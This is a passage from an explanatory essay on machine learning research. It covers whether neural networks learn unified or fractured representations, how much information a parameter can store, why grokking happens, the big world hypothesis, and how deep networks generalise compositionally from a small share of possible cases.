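The skull is a hard test for ordinary training because nothing in the task encourages the network to reuse what it learns about one half to draw the other. All 65,536 pixels are in the training set, so the network never has to predict an unseen part of the picture, and it is large enough to draw each half separately. The loss counts only errors in colour. A language model, by contrast, has to predict text it has not stored, and a single method of adding helps with sums that never appeared in training. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or trillions, but leave the question open.

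The two skulls also had very different histories. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew without a fixed target. People, who tend to like symmetry, chose the parents. The other network's target picture came from Picbreeder, so a neat way to draw it was certain to exist. Any of these differences might explain the result. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models replace the human users. Researchers can vary the number and personalities of these models, which should help to separate the effect of human taste from the effects of the other differences.

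In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wiring alone could be responsible. They kept Picbreeder's sparse pattern of connections, gave those connections new random weights and trained the network in the ordinary way. With suitable settings, some hidden neurons became symmetrical. This training involved no human guidance or long ancestry, although both had shaped the wiring.

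They then tried to find such wiring automatically. Their method compares the pictures made by neurons in the same layer, removes one of any pair that are nearly the same, and retrains what is left. In one case this cut 5,477 weights to 343. To score the result, they nudged each remaining weight and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass:

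$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{weights whose change preserves the object}}{\text{all non-zero weights}}.$$

Three other pruning methods, which left the same number of weights, scored zero on all three pictures. With the best training algorithm, the new method scored 0.18 on the skull, 0.28 on the butterfly and 0.24 on the apple. So the arrangement of the connections matters, not just their number. Even the best of these networks was still fragile under most single changes, and the scores peaked at a number of layers that differed from picture to picture.

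Two of the original authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, have since moved some way from the idea that open-ended search may be necessary. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a paper they co-wrote, add a second network that tries to compress the first one's hidden activity and then rebuild it. The first network trains on

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{rebuild}},$$

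where $L_{\text{rebuild}}$ is the second network's error and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Regular patterns are easier to rebuild, so training favours them. The method produced much more symmetrical neurons for the butterfly, though not with every random seed, and the butterfly's body came out slightly less accurate.

They also tried it on division in clock arithmetic with 97 hours, where generalisation again comes long after memorisation. The usual remedy for the delay is weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. With weight decay alone, the median network needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% on new problems, and adding the best version of the extra network cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the extra network cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs never reached 99%. This is good evidence that pressure on the representation can speed up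 generalisation. Even a simple form of pressure helped, as an extra network with fixed random weights cut the 98,000 steps to 33,000.

### Five processes in one stream of numbers

Language models learn by predicting what comes next in a text, so a better test of the hypothesis would use that kind of training. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built such a test for entanglement in transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots.

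The sequences came from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each of the $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ possible combinations had its own number, and the transformer received only those numbers, with no indication that 347, for example, stood for five separate symbols.

To predict well, the network has to track what the sequence so far implies about each process. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, but two numbers are enough to describe it because probabilities must add up to one. If the network tracks the processes separately, it needs $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions. If it tracks all their combinations, it needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$.

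After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. Tracking the combinations would have required 135 dimensions for the same share. The activity for different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so a change in one hardly affected the others. Larger networks, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the numbers with random ones, so that a network would lose some accuracy by tracking the processes separately. When a number may be noise, evidence about one process also bears on the others. The transformers still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. They stayed near ten when there was little noise, but when there was a lot they later expanded again, as training pushed them towards better predictions.

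This result counts against a general tendency of gradient training to entangle things. Shai and colleagues say it gives reason for the optimism that Kumar and colleagues question. However, the processes in the experiment were independent or nearly so, while subjects in real text are much less cleanly separated. Each process also appeared in only one form, so the experiment could not show whether a network would learn the same thing twice.

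### Learning the same text eight times

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested for fracture. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words with a number for each. Howe and Wingate had a vocabulary of $V = 16{,}384$ tokens and made up to eight copies of it. In copy $j$, counting from zero, token $t$ becomes

$$t' = jV + t.$$

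If "apple" is number 500 in the first copy, it is number 16,884 in the second. Each passage of English used one copy throughout. The grammar and facts were the same in all the copies, so a model could in principle learn English once and attach eight sets of labels to it.

The models mostly failed to share what they learned between copies. A model with 41.9 million parameters took five times as many training steps to reach a given loss with eight copies as with one. If it shared nothing, it would need about eight times as many, since each copy gets an eighth of the text. The delay grew as training went on, and the final loss also rose with the number of copies at all six model sizes, from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters.

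A unified solution was available, as with the skull. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same starting values in every copy of the vocabulary, the model learned as fast as with a single vocabulary, even though training could change each copy's values separately. They also duplicated the vocabulary of a trained one-copy model and recovered its earlier performance with only 2% more training. The starting point determined whether the model shared what it learned across copies, which fits Kumar and colleagues' emphasis on order.

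Howe and Wingate tried to remedy this by adding translations, passages that appeared first in one copy and then in another. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but with a few copies this didn't improve the rest of their learning. They began to share what they learned between copies only beyond a threshold. The billion-parameter model with eight copies improved only when translations made up half of the training data.

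Another experiment used facts about 15,000 invented people, written both as short biographies and as questions with answers. A model trained only on the biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts when continuing a biography. Recall fell to 51.5% when the model also trained on the questions with a separate vocabulary for each format, and to 18.8% when the formats shared a vocabulary. The two formats competed for space in the model, although they contained the same facts.

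These experiments are deliberately harsh. Real languages share names, numbers and often words, which can help a model connect them, but the copied vocabularies share none of these clues. The models are also tiny compared with those of late 2026, and most results come from single runs. The experiments show that fracture can happen in language models and can last through very long training, but not how much of it the largest models have.

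### Changing the structure directly

If organisation matters, changing it should change what a network can do. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested this with a guessing game. A player sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", answers left or right, and learns whether the answer was correct. Occasionally, the correct answers for all four words switch without warning. A player who has understood the game knows after one mistake that the answers for the other three words have switched too.

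Eleven open models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, managed this less often than people, who played 41 valid sessions. Zeng and Wang looked at how the models represented the current rule. Let $v_a$ be the change in a model's activity for the word $a$ when the rule switches. If the model represents the rule separately from the words, the change should point the same way for every word, so

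$$\cos(v_a, v_b) = \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{\lVert v_a \rVert \, \lVert v_b \rVert}$$

should be close to 1 for any two words. The average was 0.50 in sessions where a model made the inference and 0.41 in those where it did not.

Zeng and Wang then trained models to make these directions more parallel, without training them to predict the game's sequences. The inference appeared in 43.2% of sessions, up from 16.2%. Constraining the higher layers raised accuracy on the first telling word by about 21 percentage points, while constraining the lower layers made little difference. Ordinary training on examples of the game did better, reaching 76.1%, and also made the directions more parallel.

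So the organisation probably helps to produce the inference. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the organisation from the effect of added information about the game, because the constraint has to group the model's activity by the rule in force, which the models normally have to work out for themselves.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) studied the effects of trying to remove knowledge from a model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the English Wikipedia. For some fraction of the training, from none in one model to all in another, articles on biology could change only a small set of parameters reserved for them. The larger the fraction, the more distinct the model's representations of biology were from those of other subjects.

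The team then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model. At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the most separated models under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third, a difference within the experiment's uncertainty. Wybitul and colleagues note that the special training may have changed more than entanglement. Still, the data and unlearning methods were the same for every model, and this is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement makes a language model harder to modify without side effects.

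### Predictions for little-known subjects

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most harm in what they call the "borderlands" of knowledge, where little text exists. A model can handle a familiar subject with a separate method for every context, because it has plenty of examples of each. On an obscure subject it has to reuse a method from elsewhere, which it cannot do if that method works only in its original context. They therefore predict that models will handle new material clumsily. AI systems have since produced new mathematical results, which count against a strong version of this prediction, though not against a weaker one about how much data a model needs.

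Low scores on obscure subjects would prove little, since a perfectly organised model would also lack the facts. A fairer test would measure how much a model gains on one form of a subject from training on another. Howe and Wingate's method offers a way to do this with three models: one trained on a single form, one trained on both forms in the normal way, and one trained on both with separate vocabularies, which prevents sharing. If $A$ is accuracy on the first form, the amount of sharing is roughly

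$$s = \frac{A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{separate}}}{A_{\text{single}} - A_{\text{separate}}}.$$

An $s$ of 1 means that adding the second form does not hurt performance, and 0 means that the model does no better than if it could not share anything between the two forms. For the invented biographies, $s = (18.8 - 51.5)/(83.8 - 51.5)$, or about −1, so the two formats interfered with each other. If Kumar and colleagues are right, $s$ should be lower for rare subjects than for common ones, even when the facts are equally simple and the model has learned each form equally well.

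Training three models is too expensive at the largest scale. A cheaper test would be to teach a finished model a new method of calculation using only examples from physics, then check whether it also uses the method in accounting and in some obscure field with the same kind of sums. A unified model should use the new method in all three fields, provided it recognises the sums as the same kind. A fractured model should keep using its old method outside physics, even if it scored well in every field beforehand.

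## Why can an open-ended domain not be memorised?

A fractured network needs examples of the same skill in every context where it has to use it, and nobody can supply them all in an open-ended domain. The usual explanation is a counting argument with three premises: the domain has more distinct situations than any system can store, most situations that come up in use never came up in training, and the right answers to stored cases do not determine the right answer to a new one.

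If all of this holds, a system can only guess outside its stored cases. Let $p$ be the share of cases in use that it has stored, and $c$ the chance of guessing right. Its accuracy is then

$$p + (1-p)\,c.$$

With ten possible answers and one case in a million stored, that comes to 10.00009%, hardly better than guessing.

A domain can have too many cases to memorise and still follow a rule, so large numbers alone do not lead to this conclusion. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, which make about $8 \times 10^{19}$ ordered pairs to add. A system that had stored a trillion of these sums would have the answer for about one pair in 80 million, but anyone who can add in columns can work out the rest.

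Known answers help with new cases whenever the domain has structure. If a coin toss decided each answer, a learner who knew every answer but one would still have to guess the last. David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996. He showed that no learning method beats guessing on unseen cases when performance is averaged over all possible ways of assigning the answers, though real domains are rarely like that average.

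### Go boards, sentences and pictures

Many ordinary domains are far too large to store. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, so there are $3^{361}$ arrangements, or about $1.7 \times 10^{172}$. In 2016 the computer scientist John Tromp calculated the exact number of legal arrangements, which is about $2.1 \times 10^{170}$. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$ strings of twenty words, roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

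Nearly all of those strings are nonsense, but even if only ten words make sense at each point, $10^{20}$ strings remain. A training set of 15 trillion words contains at most 15 trillion passages of twenty words, or one for every 6.7 million strings. This calculation treats every string as equally likely, whereas short phrases such as "see you tomorrow" repeat constantly, and so do exam questions that have leaked into the training data. Long passages seldom repeat word for word unless someone is quoting.

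*Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018) contains the best-known version of the argument as applied to pictures. It describes a program that draws a single object according to 13 settings, such as the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each setting has 1,000 possible values, the program can draw $1{,}000^{13} = 10^{39}$ different pictures. A person who looked at 30 pictures a second would see only about $10^9$ in a year.

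Real scenes multiply the cases further, because they contain several objects in different arrangements, and one object can hide part of another. If we divide an object into 20 patches, each either visible or hidden, there are about a million ways to hide some of it. The surroundings vary too. When researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, the network labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird, presumably because guitars appear with people more often than with monkeys, and jungles contain more birds than guitars.

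Yuille and Liu concluded that covering such combinations would take exponentially large datasets, and that deep networks in their 2018 form were very unlikely to handle them. They made an exception for domains with little variety, such as medical scans, where the pancreas is always close to the duodenum. They also pointed out that testing has the same problem, because a random sample of test pictures can miss nearly all the combinations. They therefore recommended searching for a system's worst cases instead of relying on its average score.

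The figure of $10^{39}$ overstates how much there is to learn. Turning the camera by a third of a degree makes a new picture but rarely changes what it shows. With ten values per setting instead of 1,000, the count falls to $10^{13}$. If each setting affects the picture in its own regular way, a learner can study the settings one at a time and cover 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 values instead of $10^{39}$ combinations.

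Yuille and Liu expected compositional structure to be part of the solution, because people can learn from so few pictures, but they doubted that deep networks could exploit it. That doubt now looks too strong. Four years later, CoCa recognised most of the oddly placed household objects in ObjectNet, though it cannot have stored more than a tiny share of the possible arrangements.

### Ned Block's conversation table

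In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used the same explosion of cases in an argument about intelligence. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether a person exchanging typed messages with it could tell it from a human. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined a machine that passes an hour of this test using only a table. Its programmers list every opening message a judge could type and write one sensible reply to each. They then list everything the judge could type after each reply, answer those messages in the same way, and continue until the table covers the full hour. During the test, the machine finds the entry that matches the conversation so far and prints the reply.

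Block thought it obvious that this machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, although it behaves just like an intelligent person. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. The machine only has to be possible in principle for his argument to work.

Nobody could build such a table in practice. If each of the judge's messages is twenty words long, with ten sensible choices for each word, there are $10^{20}$ possible opening messages. After four messages from the judge there are $10^{80}$ possible conversations, so the table would need about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe.

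The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied in 2007 that this is why Turing's test can still be good evidence. A machine that fits inside the universe and keeps up a long enough conversation must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. By the same reasoning, language models must generalise to some extent, but a model could still get through a conversation by stitching together shorter pieces it has stored. The size of the table also isn't evidence about any single answer, which may well come straight from the training data.

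### How many bits fit in a parameter?

To compare a domain with a network, we need the network's capacity, the amount of information it can store. Capacity is hard to measure on ordinary text because a model can often produce a passage without having stored it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains a request for $2^{100}$ and the 31-digit answer. A model that gives the correct answer might have memorised the digits or calculated them.

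They separate the two by comparing code lengths. A model that assigns probability $P(x)$ to a text $x$ can encode it in $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, so better predictions mean shorter codes. They use a second, reference model to represent what general knowledge of the domain can predict. The amount that the first model has memorised about the text is the number of bits it saves beyond the reference:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\left(P_{\text{model}}(x),\, P_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

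If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 30, the trained model has memorised 70 bits. If both need 30, the trained model has memorised nothing, even if it predicts the passage well.

Morris and colleagues measured the limit on memorisation by training models on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps. As the researchers added sequences, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences.

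The models' storage limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each parameter took up 16 bits of memory, and doubling that to 32 raised the average stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the models did not use most of the extra precision to store data. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameter values that store the most.

For a model with a trillion parameters, 3.6 bits each would give

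$$\frac{10^{12} \times 3.6}{8} = 4.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ bytes},$$

or 450 gigabytes. That is a great deal of text, but it is tiny next to the domains above. At a single bit per position, such as whether Black is winning, 450 gigabytes would cover 3.6 trillion Go positions and leave out all but one in about $10^{158}$.

The calculation extrapolates a long way, since a trillion parameters is 50,000 times as many as the largest model in the capacity experiments had. Morris and colleagues provide some indirect support at larger sizes. They used their capacity estimate to predict how well someone could tell a model's training texts from unseen ones, and for a model with 1.5 billion parameters the predictions were within four percentage points of the measured results.

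Song and Ye (2026), in *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, used a similar method on far smaller transformers, with about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, and got only 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion parameters would hold about 98 gigabytes. The main reason for the difference is probably the training rather than the size of the networks. The training used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal activity, here a fifth of it in certain layers. Both make arbitrary details harder to retain.

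An earlier version of the same paper supports this explanation. It kept the weight decay but left out dropout when measuring capacity and reported 2.16 bits per parameter, though the two versions also differ in smaller ways. Morris and colleagues' models also trained for many more steps and had to predict every token in a sequence, while Song and Ye's predicted one label per sequence.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each invented fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit per parameter when trained on each fact 100 times. The number of bits stored per parameter therefore depends on how often each fact is repeated in training, as well as on the network itself.

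In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (October 2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They searched carefully for the best training settings and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width a network needed to store every fact grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, so the number it could store grew exponentially with its width. This result might seem to remove the limit on memorisation.

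But the width leaves out much of the network. Each subject, relation and object has its own list of numbers in an embedding table, which grows with the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues count this table's parameters separately. Their result suggests that the rest of the network can be surprisingly small, and that earlier experiments underestimated what it could do because they used short training and limited tuning. It does not mean that a fixed number of parameters can store exponentially many facts.

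No training method could make a network memorise an open-ended domain. A memory of $B$ bits has $2^B$ possible states, and $N$ independent yes-or-no answers have $2^N$ possible combinations, so the memory needs $B \ge N$ to be able to store any one of those combinations. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each could store at most 16 trillion such answers, or 2 terabytes, even if every bit were used for storage.

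### Why some networks memorise first and generalise later

Capacity also affects whether a network memorises or learns a rule. In 2022, Power and colleagues described small transformers that soon got all their training examples right but did well on new ones only much later. They called this grokking. Nanda and colleagues' clock-arithmetic networks are an example. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compares 36 runs that memorised their training set within 250 steps. None had generalised by step 5,000, but 29 eventually did. Six of the seven that never did had weaker weight decay.

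A network can change its method even after it stops making mistakes on its training data. Varma and colleagues suggest that this happens because weight decay keeps penalising large parameters. The rule can produce the same answers with smaller parameters than the memorised table, so training slowly shifts the network towards the rule. More data strengthens the effect, because only the table grows with each example.

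Morris and colleagues propose that generalisation begins when a model's capacity runs out. They trained models on collections of web text of different sizes. The models memorised small collections, but once a collection contained more information than a model could hold, memorisation fell and predictions of new text improved. On their account, a model without room for separate examples has to store what the examples have in common. With the largest collections, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than unseen passages, so their successes came from generalising. Morris and colleagues also call this shift grokking, but it came from adding data, whereas Power and colleagues saw grokking during a single training run.

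Song and Ye tested the idea on division in clock arithmetic and found that running out of capacity did not determine whether a network learned the rule without delay. On a clock with 107 hours, their capacity figure implies that about 49,000 parameters are enough to store all the training answers. Yet with nearly 137,000 parameters, at least one run in ten still learned the rule without delay. Delays appeared in every run only at about 145,000 parameters.

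They explain this as a race. For each network size, they measured how long it took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information, and how long it took to learn division. Grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became the faster of the two. The time to memorise depended mainly on $f$, the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\, e^{11.1 f} \text{ passes through the data}.$$

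A network takes about 37 passes to memorise answers that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 190 to memorise answers that fill a quarter. The same answers fill a smaller fraction $f$ of a larger network's capacity, so it memorises them sooner and is more likely to do so before it learns the rule.

Adding data has the opposite effect. On a clock with 199 hours, which gave about 19,700 training problems, 157 of 190 runs showed no delay. Song and Ye count even a delay of one pass as grokking, and their networks are tiny, so the numbers will not carry over to language models. But the trend is the same in both studies. When there is much more data than a network can easily store, training pushes it towards patterns that many examples share, whether those patterns are real rules or shortcuts.

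### Rare cases that are worth storing

Some memorising remains useful even with a good rule. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman considered data with many types of example, a few common and most rare. A collection of bird photographs, for instance, may have thousands of pigeons and only one picture of an unusual parrot. Feldman counts an example as memorised if a network is likely to get it right when it is included in the training data, but unlikely to when the network trains on all the other data without it. This differs slightly from the earlier definition, because a memorised example can still help the network with others of its type.

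The network cannot tell whether the lone parrot is a mistake in the labels or the only sample of a type that will come up again. If it ignores the photograph, it will probably get the next such parrot wrong. Feldman proved that, under his assumptions, the accuracy lost in this way is at least about

$$\tau \times m,$$

where $m$ is the number of once-seen examples that the network fails to fit, and $\tau$ is the average share of future cases that belong to a type seen once. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 training examples are the only ones of their type, and each of those types makes up one in 10,000 future cases. A network that fits none of the 2,000 then loses about 20 percentage points.

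Memorising an example helps only with cases that resemble it. In follow-up experiments on image collections, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang looked for training pictures that a network had memorised and that strongly affected its answer on a particular test picture. The two pictures usually looked very similar.

Storing rare examples also doesn't help with types that are missing from the data. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate how common these are. The share of future cases that belong to unseen types is roughly the share of training examples that are the only ones of their type, which is another 20% in the example above. More data would reduce this share, but in an open-ended domain new types keep turning up.

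Feldman's result depends on rare types being largely unrelated to other types, so that knowing the common birds does not help to identify the rare parrot. Where types share parts or follow a common rule, a network can identify more of them correctly without memorising each one.

### Is there a finished solution to learn?

In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that for many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent, the system that has to act in it. According to a summary of an earlier talk by Javed, published by the Canadian research institute Amii, such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data.

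If a domain is too large to memorise, the agent should keep learning instead of settling on one solution. Suppose a delivery robot can remember 1,000 streets and its country has a million. If its memory never changes, it knows 0.1% of the streets, but if it can replace the last town's streets with the next town's, it may always know the ones it needs.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton supports the hypothesis by arguing that the world contains many other agents, so it must be far more complex than any one of them. The interviewer objects that developers can generate unlimited artificial data, and that some companies train driverless cars mainly in simulators. Sutton replies that any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Javed agrees that simulators are useful but points out that engineers have to keep correcting them against reality, and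 he would prefer agents that build and correct their own. That is a fair account of how simulators improve, but it does not show that a car trained in a good one must keep learning on the road.

Attempts to make the big world hypothesis precise have usually given the agent a fixed limit. For instance, *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes minimising an agent's average error over an endless future, subject to a cap on its capacity. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues object that such caps can be arbitrary and hard to enforce in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025). They instead make the agent part of its environment, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent occupies finitely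 many cells of an endless grid, so there is always behaviour it cannot produce, however large it is.

They then give the agent a goal called interactivity. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ the length of the shortest one that can also use $y$. Interactivity is

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}),$$

where both terms refer to the agent's own inputs and actions. An agent that repeats one action scores close to zero because its future is simple. Random behaviour also scores close to zero, because the past does not help to predict it. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but follows from experience.

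Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing a practical version of this goal is always limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. That version scores the agent by comparing the errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that keeps learning, so the score falls to zero as soon as learning stops. The second half of the theorem therefore follows almost directly from the choice of goal. The theorem shows that some goals have no finished solution, but not that driving or translation is one of them.

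Their experiment is more informative about current networks. The agent observed only its own actions and had to keep them complex but learnable. Deep networks with the usual activation function, max(0, z), soon collapsed to a low score. Networks without it, whose layers compute only weighted sums, did not collapse, and they scored higher when they were wider and especially when they were deeper. Extra capacity is of little use for tracking a changing world if the network loses its ability to learn.

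The opposing view is that the world is simple enough for a large network to capture in a fixed solution. Physics offers some support for this. Yuille and Liu contrast Newton's laws, which have very few adjustable numbers, with Ptolemy's model of the planets, which needed a lot of data to set its many circles. A network that learned Newton's laws would not need to store the planets' positions for each night, and the laws would not go out of date.

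Short rules do not guarantee a short solution. The rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody has found a compact description of perfect play, and KataGo still had blind spots after extensive practice. The Game of Life has even simpler rules, yet its patterns can simulate any computer, so no fixed program can predict everything they will eventually do. Some facts follow no rule that an agent could work out in advance, such as which shops have closed this week or what a stranger is thinking.

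The hypothesis is therefore more convincing for changing facts and for other people than for skills such as arithmetic, where a finished method exists. Even for changing facts, an agent may not need new parameters. A model that reads today's train timetable can give the right departure time with the same parameters as yesterday. In the interview, Sutton complains that a language model's weights never change once it is in use, while the interviewer points to the notes it keeps about its users and what it learns within a conversation.

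## How can a network generalise from a tiny share of the cases?

A domain with compositional structure has far fewer parts than combinations. A hundred verbs and a hundred adverbs make 10,000 pairs, but anyone who knows those 200 words and how an adverb changes a verb can understand every pair. If they learn one more verb, they can understand a hundred new pairs.

This only helps if the parts are already known. An image classifier has to learn both the parts and the labels from the same examples.

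### Interchangeable pairs

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, measured how many examples a network needs to generalise, using an artificial task called the Random Hierarchy Model. The task imitates how a picture of an animal contains a face, which contains eyes, which consist of edges.

Suppose there are eight classes. A program replaces a class with a pair of high-level features, chosen at random from eight pairs that represent that class. It then replaces each feature with a pair of lower-level features, again chosen from eight, and after four levels of rules it has a string of 16 symbols. The network must predict the class from the string. Pairs that represent the same feature are like synonyms, so swapping one for another never changes the class.

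With $n_c$ classes, $m$ interchangeable versions of each feature, $L$ levels and $s$ parts per feature, the number of possible strings is

$$P_{\max} = n_c\, m^{(s^L-1)/(s-1)}.$$

In the example, the program makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices for each string, so there are $8 \times 8^{15} = 8^{16}$ strings, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$. Networks with a single hidden layer learned such tasks only after training on a significant fraction of all the possible strings. Networks with more layers than the task had levels needed only about

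$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

examples to bring their errors below a tenth of what guessing would give. That predicts 8 × 8⁴ = 32,768 examples here, or one string in 8.6 billion. A fifth level would raise the number of strings to about $8 \times 10^{28}$, but the number of examples needed would grow only eightfold.

Deep networks need so few examples because they can learn which pairs of symbols are interchangeable. Within any class, pairs that stand for the same feature are equally common, which usually isn't true of pairs that stand for different features. A learner can find the interchangeable pairs by counting how often each pair appears in each class. It can then replace each pair with a single symbol for its feature, which shortens the string from 16 symbols to 8, and repeat the process at the next level.

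The counts have to be accurate enough to show the differences. If each level has $v = 8$ symbols, there are $mv = 64$ possible pairs. A pair's frequency in a class typically differs from an even share by a fraction of about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$, which is 1/8. With $P$ examples, a given pair appears in a given place and class about $P/(n_c m v)$ times, and this count varies by chance by a fraction of about $\sqrt{n_c m v/P}$. With 32,768 examples, the average count is 64 and the chance variation is also 1/8. With far fewer examples, chance variation hides the differences.

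Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether trained networks group interchangeable pairs by swapping such pairs in the input and measuring how much the hidden layers changed. The deeper layers stopped reacting to the swaps at about the number of training examples the network needed to learn the task. The networks also needed pairs to be more common in some classes than in others. In a version that kept the compositional structure but made every pair equally common in every class, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of the possible strings.

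The law assumes that the rules are random, every choice is equally likely, and the data contain no errors. It also assumes that each pair stands for only one feature, whereas an English word such as "bank" has several meanings, and that each feature occupies a fixed block of neighbouring symbols. The formula is an approximation for large $m$, and it holds only if the training method lets the network learn its own features.

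Cagnetta and colleagues applied the formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 versions of each feature, they estimated that a network would need about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support for the formula because the range is wide and nobody knows the right values for real pictures.

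The test strings also come from the training distribution. In this artificial task, every correlation between a pair and a class comes from the true rules, so a network can safely rely on it. In photographs, the same kind of counting would also link grass to cows, because the two often appear together.

### Walk twice, jump twice

A harder test uses combinations deliberately left out of the training data. Lake and Baroni built one called SCAN for *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network reads a command such as "walk twice" and must write the actions WALK WALK.

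According to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks of the time were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample. They did very poorly when the test required longer sequences of actions than those in training, or used a word they had learned only in isolation. For example, a network might learn "jump" by itself and "walk twice", then fail on "jump twice". A person who learns a new adjective can immediately use it in any sentence.

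Success on SCAN is harder to interpret than failure. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that overly simple models can do well on it without generalising compositionally, and proposes a harder version.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed the training instead of the network's design. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In one task "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so that "dax fep" gives three red circles. In the next task the same words meant something else. The network saw a few examples in each task and then had to interpret new instructions. Memorising meanings from earlier tasks didn't help, so it had to work them out from the examples.

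The network followed the rules of a grammar it had never seen in 82.4% of its answers, compared with 80.7% for 25 people. The rates are close partly because Lake and Baroni mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the human rate. When the best-performing copy of the network always gave its most likely answer, it made no mistakes.

Lake and Baroni used a similar method on SCAN, shuffling the meanings of words during training. The error rate on new uses of "jump" fell from 99.27% to 0.22%, with the same basic type of network. But on commands that needed longer outputs than those in training, the network trained this way got every answer wrong. They argue that practice on many grammars makes a new grammar a familiar kind of task. It does not prepare the network for kinds of task it never practised.

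### Which combinations does a network need to see?

Large models don't usually get such special training, so researchers have asked whether ordinary training on more data has the same effect. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built families of tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set. Each module was a table of numbers, and for each task the model had to imitate a small network made by adding several of these tables together. As standard networks grew larger and trained on more tasks, they learned to handle combinations they had never trained on. The number of training tasks they needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

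Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can represent such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every task would take exponentially more neurons. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

Scale helped only when the training tasks covered the family well enough. A network cannot learn a module that never appears in training, and it did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare. It also failed when the modules formed separate groups. If module A appears only with B, and C only with D, the training tasks again underspecify the rule, because rules that give the same answers on all of those tasks can give different answers when A is combined with C.

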